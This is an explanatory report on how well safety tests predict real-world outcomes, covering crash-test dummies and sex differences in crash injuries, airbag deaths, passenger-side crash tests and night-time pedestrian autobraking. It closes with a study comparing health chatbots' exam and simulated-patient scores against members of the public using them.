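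Women in the front seats of vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009 were 18.3% (±1.2 points) more likely to die than men. For model years 2010 to 2020, the difference was 6.3% (±5.4 points), a statistically significant fall. The estimate for 2015 to 2020 was 2.9% (±9.8 points), so women's risk could have been anywhere from 7% lower to 13% higher than men's. The gap has narrowed a great deal, but the latest estimate is too imprecise to show whether it has closed.

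Both front occupants were belted in 83% of the newer vehicles and 31% of the older ones, which could have distorted the comparison. But the gap also narrowed among belted people alone, from 21.0% in vehicles without airbags to 9.7% in those with two front airbags, and to 5.8% where the belts also had pretensioners and load limiters. When a car was hit on the occupant's own side, however, women's risk stayed at least 20% higher than men's with every type of protection.

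*Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) seems less encouraging. Abrams and Bass found that in crashes from 2010 to 2020, 25-year-old women in passenger cars were still 12% more likely to die than men of that age, with an interval from 4% to 21%. The two results are compatible because Abrams and Bass sorted crashes by date, so their recent crashes include many older cars, and because Noh and colleagues also found the widest gap among young adults. Noh and colleagues put women's extra risk at 9.1% in crashes from 2015 to 2019, across vehicles and adults of all ages.

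### Do male-based dummies cause the gap?

Crash-test dummies are a popular explanation for women's worse injuries. iMagazine's *Przez dekady testy zderzeniowe faworyzowały mężczyzn* (2026), a Polish article whose title means "For decades crash tests favoured men", says that official tests ignored female anatomy for fifty years and that women suffered much worse injuries as a result. NHTSA's press release on the injury study makes a weaker claim, that the results reaffirm the importance of its new female dummy. But the study has no variable for which dummies a carmaker used, so it can't separate the effects of badly designed tests from those of greater physical vulnerability.

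The history of the gap is evidence against dummies as its main cause. In vehicles from model years 1960 to 1966, before dummies entered US regulations, women in the front seats were 21.8% more likely to die than men, with a margin of 9.6 points. Among unbelted people in vehicles without airbags, women were 20.8% more likely to die. Belts and airbags tuned to the wrong body can't explain that second gap, because these people were using neither. Engineers may still have designed dashboards and steering columns around men, but they could have done that without a male dummy.

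Restraint design does seem to affect the gap, though. In cars without airbags whose shoulder belts moved into place automatically, belted women were 31.1% more likely to die than men, the largest gap for any type of protection in cars. The margin of error is nearly 9 points, so the true figure may be close to that for other belts. Still, the gap falls from 31% to about 6% in the best-equipped vehicles, which is hard to explain by women's bodies alone, since those have not changed.

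Vehicle choice and crash type explain part of the difference in injuries. According to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women*, more than 20% of the men crashed in pickups, against less than 5% of the women, and men tended to crash in heavier vehicles even within a class. When one car hit the back or side of another, men were more often driving the striking car, which is the safer one to be in. These factors could account for nearly all of the difference in serious injuries in the IIHS data, but not for the difference in moderate leg injuries. Women were still more than two and a half times as likely as men to suffer moderate leg injuries in compatible crashes.

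An Austrian study compared women and men in the same car. TU Graz's *New study* (2026) reports that, in accidents from 2012 to 2024, the woman's risk of injury was 1.6 times the man's. Corina Klug, who coordinated the project, told BBC Science Focus (*Why women are 60% more likely to be injured*) that vehicle type, speed and crash configuration therefore could not explain the difference. She is right, but two people in one car sit in different seats, and often differ in age and posture. Double-pair comparison controls for seat position better because it compares women drivers with men drivers.

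Seating position is hard to study because large crash databases rarely record it in detail. NHTSA examined individual fatal frontal crashes involving belted occupants of modern cars, and reported to Congress in 2026 that personal factors such as age, stature, belt use and seating position affected 32% of the women and 18% of the men. These percentages combine the factors, so they don't show how much sitting close to the wheel matters alone. NHTSA is also studying whether ankles respond differently when the foot is on the brake rather than the accelerator, and has varied the knee-to-dashboard distance in computer simulations of ankle injury.

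According to NHTSA's press release, height had no significant association with injury risk for 86% of the injuries in Craig and colleagues' study. This makes it less likely that women are hurt mainly because they are short. The evidence is limited, though, because 35% of the people had no recorded height and a non-significant result may just reflect too little data. The models also compare women with men of the same height, so the 46% excludes any extra harm that comes from being short. If sex does matter more than height, a dummy of an average woman could be more useful than a better dummy of a very small woman.

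The remaining explanation is physiology, meaning differences in bone, muscle and the shape of the skeleton. Researchers naturally suspect it when a difference in injuries remains after they control for other factors, but that difference also reflects anything they couldn't measure, such as posture. Even if physiology creates the difference, poor dummies may be the reason it persists. If a given force breaks a woman's ankle more easily than a man's, a car can still protect her by keeping the force lower, and engineers are more likely to design for that if their tests reveal the problem.

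On this evidence, male-based dummies can't explain why women were more likely to die. They may explain part of the remaining difference in moderate injuries. No field study has isolated their share, and doing so would be difficult because nearly all carmakers have had to use the same few dummies.

### How deaths converged with a poor dummy

The small female Hybrid III scores poorly in comparisons with human bodies, especially in the chest. Yet the gap in deaths between women and men narrowed during the years when it was the only small female dummy in US frontal tests. NHTSA began using it in its frontal standard in 2003 and in its star ratings in model year 2011.

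One reason may be that a dummy can be useful without being accurate. If its chest always compresses too little, its readings will be wrong, but an engineer comparing two seat belts can still learn which is gentler. A BioRank score does not measure how reliably a dummy ranks two designs correctly. A small dummy, even a crude one, can also reveal the danger of sitting close to an airbag.

Another reason is that many improvements protect everyone. A stronger passenger compartment keeps the dashboard off occupants of either sex, and a load limiter caps the belt force on any chest. Women may have gained more from such changes because their risk of injury was higher to begin with. Brumbelow and Jermakian found that, for most types of injury, better vehicle design had helped women at least as much as men.

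The female dummy may not have caused the gap in deaths between women and men to narrow. Airbags, better belts and new side-impact tests arrived over the same period, and the gap was already narrower in vehicles with airbags. Still, the narrowing shows that a dummy can have poor biofidelity without the gap in deaths widening for the people it represents. In frontal crashes, the largest difference between women's and men's injuries is now in the foot and ankle. The star rating leaves out those injuries, so a more lifelike dummy alone would not fix the difference.

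### The Volvo study behind the October headlines

On 8 October 2026, news outlets reported a Swedish study that seemed to show Volvo closing the gap between women and men. iMagazine wrote that women's risk of serious injury in Volvos had fallen by 88% since the 1970s, against 79% for drivers overall. The summary of *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* (Jervis, 2026) said that female passengers don't get the same protection "unless they are in a Volvo". The headline of Volvo Cars' press release claimed that research "proves" its cars protect women and men equally.

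The source is a conference paper from Volvo's own safety researchers, Jakobsson and Broberg (2026), in *Designing for Equal Occupant Protection*. Since 1970 the company has collected data on Volvos in Swedish crashes with repair costs above a set threshold. An insurer reports the crash, Volvo sends the owner a questionnaire, and a physician codes injuries from medical records if the injured person agrees. The paper covers 41,620 belted drivers aged 13 or over. The "serious" injuries in the news reports include moderate ones, since the paper counts everything from grade 2 upwards:

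| Model years | Men injured | Women injured |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| 1980s | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| 1990s | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 2000s | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 2010s | 2.0% | 2.1% |

A fall from 12.3% to 2.1% is a reduction of 83%, but the paper's text gives 88%, with a confidence interval of 75% to 88%. An estimate would not normally equal the upper limit of its confidence interval, so the 88% is probably an error that the news reports repeated. In frontal crashes alone, the risk fell slightly less for women (76%) than for men (80%).

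The near-equality in the 2010s is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on about 34 injured women and 83 injured men. Women's true risk could be anywhere from about 30% lower than men's to more than 50% higher, so the data don't rule out a difference as large as the one Craig and colleagues found. The comparison also doesn't control for crash severity, and only about 30% of owners now return the questionnaire. Every car in the data is a Volvo, so the study can't show that other makes protect women less well.

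Jakobsson and Broberg credit the improvement to Volvo's practice of starting from real crashes instead of official tests. Its engineers put the side airbag in the seatback instead of the door so that it would be in the right place for people of different sizes, wherever they set the seat. After finding in the late 1980s that leg injuries were still common, the engineers also drew up guidelines on pedals, footwell intrusion and other causes. Jakobsson later estimated that the resulting changes cut moderate or worse injuries to the foot, ankle and lower leg by about 60%. These examples suggest that a carmaker can use field data to make up for some of what its dummies miss. The paper doesn't compare Volvo with a similar company that relied on official tests alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from this way of working.

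### Whiplash, seat by seat

Researchers can test the dummies more closely for whiplash, a soft-tissue neck injury. The seat provides most of the protection in a rear impact, so they can compare how a particular seat performs with dummies and with real women and men.

Rear-impact tests use an average male dummy largely because other tests already did. Astrid Linder, a Swedish safety researcher, worked on the first dummy for low-speed rear impacts as a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology in the 1990s. In Autocar Professional's *Women are more at risk of whiplash injuries than men*, she said the project was a collaboration with Volvo, Saab, the supplier Autoliv and the insurer Folksam, and that they made the dummy the size of an average man because frontal and side tests already used that size for the driver.

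Carmakers then developed seats to reduce whiplash. Using Swedish injury data, Kullgren and Krafft (2010) found that these seats cut the risk of permanent impairment by about 60% for men but only about 45% for women, compared with standard seats. Men were left with about 40% of the risk they had in standard seats and women with about 55%, so the ratio of women's risk to men's rose by more than a third (0.55 / 0.40 = 1.375). For deaths, by contrast, newer protection narrowed the gap.

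Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, studied one of these seats, from the Saab 9-3, to find out why its head restraint had reduced men's risk more than women's in real crashes. The restraint moved forward in a crash to catch the head early. The researchers ran six sled tests on seats from model years 1998 to 2002, using the standard average male dummy and a prototype dummy of an average woman. The tests used the European consumer test's medium pulse, a change in speed of 16 km/h.

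Both dummies scored well below the recommended limit of 15 m²/s² on the usual neck injury criterion, which reflects how far the head lags behind the upper body. But a related measure for the opposite movement, in which the head moves forward relative to the body, was almost twice as high for the female dummy. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the head restraint may push an average woman's head forward. If so, the standard dummy was the wrong size to show the problem, and the usual criterion would not have shown it even with a female dummy in the seat.

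Svensson, Linder and Folksam's Anders Kullgren extended the comparison to a second seat, from the Audi A4. Both seats had protected women and men differently in real crashes, and the two dummies also responded differently in the tests. The researchers describe their study as the first published one to use average-sized dummies of both sexes and link the results to real injuries.

Two seats are enough to show that designers can't assume a good result with a male dummy carries over to women, because one clear counterexample refutes that assumption. But they can't show how common the problem is, or that the female dummy's readings predict women's injuries. A measure unrelated to injury would still put two seats in the right order half the time. The researchers also knew the real-world results before they ran the tests, which makes it easier to find a measure that fits. And the female dummy is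 a prototype, so some of the difference could come from how it is built.

Other research supports the general point. Linder, Holmqvist and Svensson simulated both sexes in a simplified seat at the three severities of the European test, and the neck injury criterion was higher for the average woman at all three. Carlsson, Siegmund and colleagues compared female and male volunteers in mild rear impacts and warned that testing only with male dummies may limit how well seats protect both sexes. Neither result shows how many injuries a female dummy would have prevented.

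To test whether the choice of dummy has left women less protected, researchers would need to test many more seats with both dummies, predict which ones protect women less well, and only then check the predictions against insurance records. If the female dummy's readings predicted the worse seats and the male dummy's did not, that would be strong evidence that it has.

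## Airbags, car structures and automatic brakes built around one test condition

A crash test fixes the size of the dummy, its distance from the dashboard, the speed, and which part of the car hits the barrier. Carmakers know these conditions in advance and design for them. US airbags of the 1990s, the front corners of some small SUVs and some automatic brakes for pedestrians did well in their tests but badly in other conditions that are common on the road.

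### An unbelted man at 30 mph

In 1984 the US Department of Transportation issued a rule that cars must protect people in the front seats without any action on their part. According to NHTSA, the rule was meant especially for people who didn't wear seat belts, at a time when belt use was only 12.5%. Carmakers could comply by fitting either automatic belts or airbags, but a 1991 law required airbags in all new cars by September 1997.

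The compliance test was a crash into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph, with dummies the size of an average man in the front seats. The dummies' head and chest readings had to stay under set limits both with and without belts. An unbelted person keeps moving forward at up to the car's original speed, so the airbag has to fill before they reach the steering wheel or dashboard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) accepts that a car might need a very fast airbag to pass this test.

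An airbag pushes hardest as it starts to inflate. A man sitting well back hits the bag after it has filled, but someone leaning against the cover is struck first by the cover bursting open and then by the bag unfolding. A more powerful inflator can therefore improve the test result while striking the person near the cover harder. The test did not measure this because no dummy sat close enough to the airbag.

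NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) reports 158 confirmed deaths caused by airbags as of 1 April 2000: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. Another 38 deaths were still under investigation. Most of the confirmed deaths happened in fairly slow crashes that the victims would probably have survived without serious injury if the airbag had not deployed. Eighteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads very close to the dashboard. Most of the older children wore no belt and slid forward when the driver braked before the crash.

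Short drivers were also at risk. By February 1997, NHTSA knew of 21 drivers killed by airbags, ten of whom were 5 feet 2 inches or shorter. But the agency concluded that the common factor in all the deaths was being very close to the airbag, whatever the victim's height, weight, sex or age. A test using a small dummy in a normal seating position could therefore have missed the danger too.

Over nearly the same period, airbags saved far more people than they killed. NHTSA estimated the number saved by comparing deaths in vehicles with and without airbags:

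| Seat | Saved, 1986 to 1 March 2000 | Killed, to 1 April 2000 | Saved per person killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4,496 | 60 | 75 |
| Front passenger | 807 | 98 | 8 |
| Both | 5,303 | 158 | 34 |

The passenger figure also combines groups that fared differently. In a later evaluation, NHTSA described the passengers these airbags saved as adults and teenagers, while nearly all the passengers they killed were children. For young children in the front seat, the airbag probably did more harm than good. Most of the lives saved were in crashes where the car's speed changed by more than 20 mph, which is fairly close to the test condition.

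The test required powerful airbags, but it did not require them to inflate just as powerfully in minor crashes. NHTSA pointed out in 1997 that its standard had always allowed inflators with two power levels, devices that switched the airbag off for a badly placed occupant, and sensors that did not trigger it in slow crashes. The agency had mentioned some of these ideas in 1984, but cars could pass the test just as easily without them.

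### Weaker airbags and new tests

In March 1997 NHTSA gave carmakers a quick way to reduce the power of their airbags. Instead of the unbelted barrier crash, they could use a sled test, in which all or part of the car slows from 30 mph to a stop following a standard deceleration curve. The dummy still represented an average man without a seat belt, but the stop was gentler than in a 30 mph barrier crash. NHTSA hoped carmakers would cut airbag power by 20 to 35% on average.

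The carmakers' association had first proposed a stop lasting 143 milliseconds. NHTSA tried this and found that a car could pass without an airbag. The association then shortened the stop to 125 milliseconds, but one car still barely met the existing limits without an airbag. NHTSA added limits on neck injury, which its tests showed a car could meet only with an airbag.

The sled test reproduced a crash less faithfully than the barrier test, because it left out the crumpling of the car's structure, any intrusion into the passenger compartment and impacts at an angle. Yet airbags killed fewer people in the cars that followed. In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, 66% fewer than the 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models. Early data suggested that the 1998 models protected people in frontal crashes about as well as earlier ones.

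Weaker inflators were only part of the reason. Carmakers also set airbags deeper in the steering wheel and folded them differently, and more parents put young children in the back seat. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding there rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999. Still, the episode suggests that a more realistic test can lead to a more dangerous product if the test leaves out the people the product harms.

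The sled test also left out children and small women. NHTSA's rule of May 2000 added dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. Carmakers could either switch the passenger airbag off when a young child was in the seat or make it inflate gently. To test gentle inflation, a laboratory places an unbelted child dummy against the dashboard and sets off the airbag. It tests the driver's airbag the same way, with the small female dummy against the steering wheel.

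The rule also brought back the unbelted barrier crash, at up to 25 mph, with dummies representing an average man and a small woman. Another test uses a belted small female dummy and a barrier that covers part of the car's front. It checks for airbags that go off so late that an unbelted person would already have moved forward into them. Carmakers had to start meeting these requirements in September 2003.

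The test with an unbelted dummy was still useful, even though it had encouraged the forceful airbags and about two-thirds of Americans wore seat belts by then. The dummy represented most of the people who died in frontal crashes, more than two-thirds of whom were unbelted. Of the people whom airbags had saved, 72% were also unbelted. NHTSA estimated that even if belt use rose to 85%, unbelted people would still account for 60% of the lives saved.

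The main dispute was over the speed of the unbelted test. Several consumer groups wanted to keep it at 30 mph. Carmakers, airbag suppliers and the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, preferred 25 mph because they feared that the higher speed would bring back powerful airbags. NHTSA chose 25 mph as an interim limit, to prioritise the people most at risk from airbags. It admitted that it couldn't rule out worse protection in high-speed crashes if carmakers weakened their airbags too much.

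The agency had faced the same choice in 1997, when critics warned that weaker airbags might cause more deaths than they prevented. It said it would accept even that result to save young children, who can't judge the risk or protect themselves, while adults can put on a belt. It also feared that the public would turn against airbags if they kept killing children in minor crashes. Better dummies could have made the estimates on both sides more accurate, but the agency would still have had to decide how much weight to give a child's life against an unbelted adult's.

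### Seven SUVs hit on the other side

IIHS began its own crash ratings in 1995 with a test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. It later studied crashes that had killed or badly injured people in cars with good ratings on that test. In 2012 it added the small overlap test, in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree or a pole. The impact bypasses the main structure at the front of the car, so cars that did well in the older test could do badly in this one.

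IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response to the test, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

Researchers then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, wrote up the research. Only one SUV would have earned a good rating on both sides:

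| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Nearly identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar structure |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but the barrier pushed substantially further in |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but the barrier pushed substantially further in |
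| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different; 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different; 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

The ratings slightly exaggerate how often carmakers had strengthened only one side. IIHS thought the small differences between sides in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests, and the Encore lost its good rating because of its airbags. The other four of the seven had a clearly weaker passenger side. In the CX-5 and Forester, engineers couldn't see a difference between the two sides even after removing the bumper covers. Becky Mueller, who led the study, had found in earlier work that carmakers often strengthen the passenger compartment by using a different material or adding a few millimetres of thickness. IIHS thinks these two cars had such changes on the driver's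 side only.

A further check gives better evidence that the test itself mattered. IIHS crashed a RAV4 and a CR-V on the passenger's side in the older 40% overlap test, and both performed at the level of a good rating. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, so a carmaker selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 therefore protected passengers well in the crash that testers routinely ran on both sides, but poorly in the one they routinely ran only on the left. Two cars are too few to show how general the pattern was, but it's hard to explain the RAV4's results by anything peculiar to its passenger side.

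IIHS didn't test the passenger's side of earlier versions of these cars, so its results don't show that protection there had fallen. It may have stayed the same while the driver's side improved. In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side too. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round.

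Designing for a test can still save many lives. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvements on IIHS's front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 people from 1999 to 2024. For belted people in the front seats, the death rate in frontal crashes was 20% lower in vehicles with a good driver-side small overlap rating than in those with lower ratings. All three work for IIHS, and they adjusted little for differences between the people who drive each kind of car, but their figures are broadly similar to those from earlier studies that adjusted for these differences.

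### Automatic brakes and reflective clothing

Many new cars brake automatically when their cameras or radar detect a pedestrian ahead. IIHS started rating these systems in daylight in 2019, and in 2020 made a high rating a condition of its safety awards. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that by 2022, 19 of 23 midsize cars, midsize SUVs and small pickups had one of the top two daylight ratings. When IIHS tested the same vehicles at night, only four received the top rating and more than half received the basic rating or no credit, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Few Vehicles Excel in New Nighttime Pedestrian Autobrake Test* (2022).

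Real crashes show a similar gap. The systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads, and nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness. This may be partly because carmakers focused on the daylight test, but detecting people is also harder at night.

The night test also had a narrow condition, since the standard IIHS dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph with an adult dummy crossing in front of them. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Those strips help human drivers by highlighting the movement of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey also varied the street lighting from none to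 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends at crosswalks.

Over 167 runs, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. With low beams, the results were:

| Clothing | Street lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
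|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Forester's only collision was with the dummy wearing the strips at 10 lux, and it cut its speed by more than 80% before impact. The overall collision rates don't estimate how often these cars would hit real pedestrians, because the researchers chose the mix of clothing and lighting. The researchers also counted any contact as a collision, even if the car had slowed a lot. The most worrying result is that neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the strips under any lighting, though both slowed for plain black clothing at 20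 lux.

Kidd and Spivey suggest the systems may have mistaken the strips for separate objects instead of a person, but they couldn't confirm this. They also warn that strict specifications for test dummies may encourage carmakers to design detection software too narrowly. The CR-V fits this explanation because it had earned the second-highest rating in the earlier night test. The CX-5 is weaker evidence because IIHS had not rated it at night. Carmakers can still build a system that isn't too narrow when the test uses standard dummies. "It can be done", Kidd said in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025). The Forester had earned the top rating on the same dummies and still braked for almost everything.

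The experiment used a stand-in for road workers too. Their reflective strips are usually on bright orange or yellow clothing, not black. The American Automobile Association, a motoring organisation, tested four cars with a dummy in a real high-visibility outfit. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports how many runs at night ended without a collision:

| Car | 2019 model, ordinary clothing | 2024 or 2025 model, ordinary clothing | 2024 or 2025 model, high-visibility clothing |
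|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The newer cars were far better at night than the 2019 models. High-visibility clothing slightly improved the overall result, from 60% to 65%, but the Accord went from braking in three of five runs with ordinary clothing to braking in none. Five runs per car are too few to be sure of any one change, though the CR-V, another Honda, had also failed to respond to reflective clothing in the IIHS experiment.

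In daylight the Accord avoided the dummy every time, in both ordinary and high-visibility clothing. Its worst result came only when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing in the dark. Testers who tried high-visibility clothing only in daylight, and darkness only with ordinary clothing, would have found that the car was unreliable at night, but not that it did not respond at all to a road worker in the dark.

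Kidd and Spivey recommend adding more kinds of clothing to official tests, as does AAA. The systems are still changing. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the 2026 Mazda CX-5 among the winners, so the new model has a good rating for pedestrian braking. That rating alone doesn't show whether the car now brakes for someone wearing reflective strips.

### Optimising for a test without cheating

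Engineers work within limits on money, time and weight, and regulators and buyers mostly see official test results, so carmakers reasonably improve a design until it passes. The effect in other conditions depends on what they change. Extra steel in the left front corner does little to protect the right one. A more powerful airbag inflator helps a man sitting well back but hurts a child against the dashboard. Other changes help in many kinds of crash, which is one way ratings based on a few tests can save thousands of lives.

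A rising test score is therefore good evidence that cars do better in conditions like those of the test, but not that they do better in other conditions. To find out how far the improvement extends, testers can change one condition in a way that carmakers had no particular reason to prepare for. IIHS did this by moving the barrier to the other side of the car and by changing the dummy's clothes. Such a check is most informative the first time, because carmakers design for it once it becomes part of the official rating. Testers then need to change a different condition.

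None of these failures required cheating. The airbags of the 1990s were as powerful on the road as in the laboratory, and RAV4 buyers got the same strong left corner that IIHS had tested. By contrast, Volkswagen's emissions software detected the laboratory test and ran the engine differently during it. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The driver-side test result was accurate for the driver's side, though a carmaker may still be at fault for knowingly leaving passengers with less protection.

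These two problems need different remedies. If a carmaker has optimised for one condition, regulators can add the missing one to the test, as NHTSA did for children close to the airbag. If a product can detect a test, adding more tests that it can also detect will only produce more passes, so testers have to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use or measure the product while people are using it.

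## Health chatbots tested with exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test a chatbot's medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, and some also use simulated patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test alongside a randomised trial with members of the public. The models scored higher on both tests than participants did when using them, and those participants did no better than a control group. Surveys cited in the paper suggest that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month.

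### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Each scenario gave the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details. The doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

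Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults played the patients, in up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant. The conditions they named counted as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list.

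When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its rate at about 48% at most. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in under 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the condition was.

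The scoring rule may exaggerate the 60-point drop in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. Only one course of action could be given, and the drop on that measure was about 12 points and not statistically significant for Llama 3. This smaller drop is probably the better guide to harm, because the course of action determines what care a patient gets. The scoring rule doesn't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups were people filling in the same form.

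Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford, and a few work for AI companies or for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They declare no competing interests. One of the study's leaders acknowledges support from Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Prolific would benefit if developers followed the paper's recommendation to do more testing with people, but the paper states that funders had no role in the analysis.

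### From symptoms to a decision

A model that reads the scenario has every fact the doctors wrote down. In a conversation, it has only what the user types, and the user then has to make sense of the reply. The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions to see how much was lost at each step:

| Model | Named when the model read the scenario | Named by the model in conversation | Named in the user's final answer |
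|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they were given the scenario directly. The share of users who named a relevant condition in their answers was at least another 34 points lower, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had named one. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversation scores overlap.

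Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A grader that checks whether a reply contains the right condition would pass many conversations in which the user chose the wrong one.

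Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

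The models made mistakes of their own. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two other cases, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

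Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, one because it "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, however, the user steered it to the correct conclusion.

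Two people using GPT-4o described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one message said that the headache had come on suddenly, an important sign of such a bleed. That detail may not explain the different advice, because chatbots can vary their replies to identical messages. Advising rest was dangerous even without it, since the three shared symptoms can also mean meningitis. A tester who had tried only the message that led to the emergency advice would have passed GPT-4o on this scenario.

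### Exam scores

For the exam comparison, the researchers used MedQA, a popular benchmark built from medical licensing questions. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model, giving 30 comparisons for each of the two tasks.

The models' exam scores were higher than the scores of the people using them in 26 of the 30 comparisons for the course of action, and in all 30 for naming conditions. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60% on the exam. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while the people using it scored below 20%.

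Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results, which is a more serious fault than being too high. If exams always overstated performance by 40 points, a developer could subtract 40. Without a correlation, a developer can't correct the scores or use them to predict which medical topics will cause users trouble. However, some of the scores are rough because they come from few questions, six on tinnitus and ten on the brain bleed. Chance errors in such small sets make any real correlation look weaker.

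### Simulated patients in place of people

The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing every patient. They gave it a scenario and told it to use everyday language, keep its messages short and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. It talked to one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

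| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

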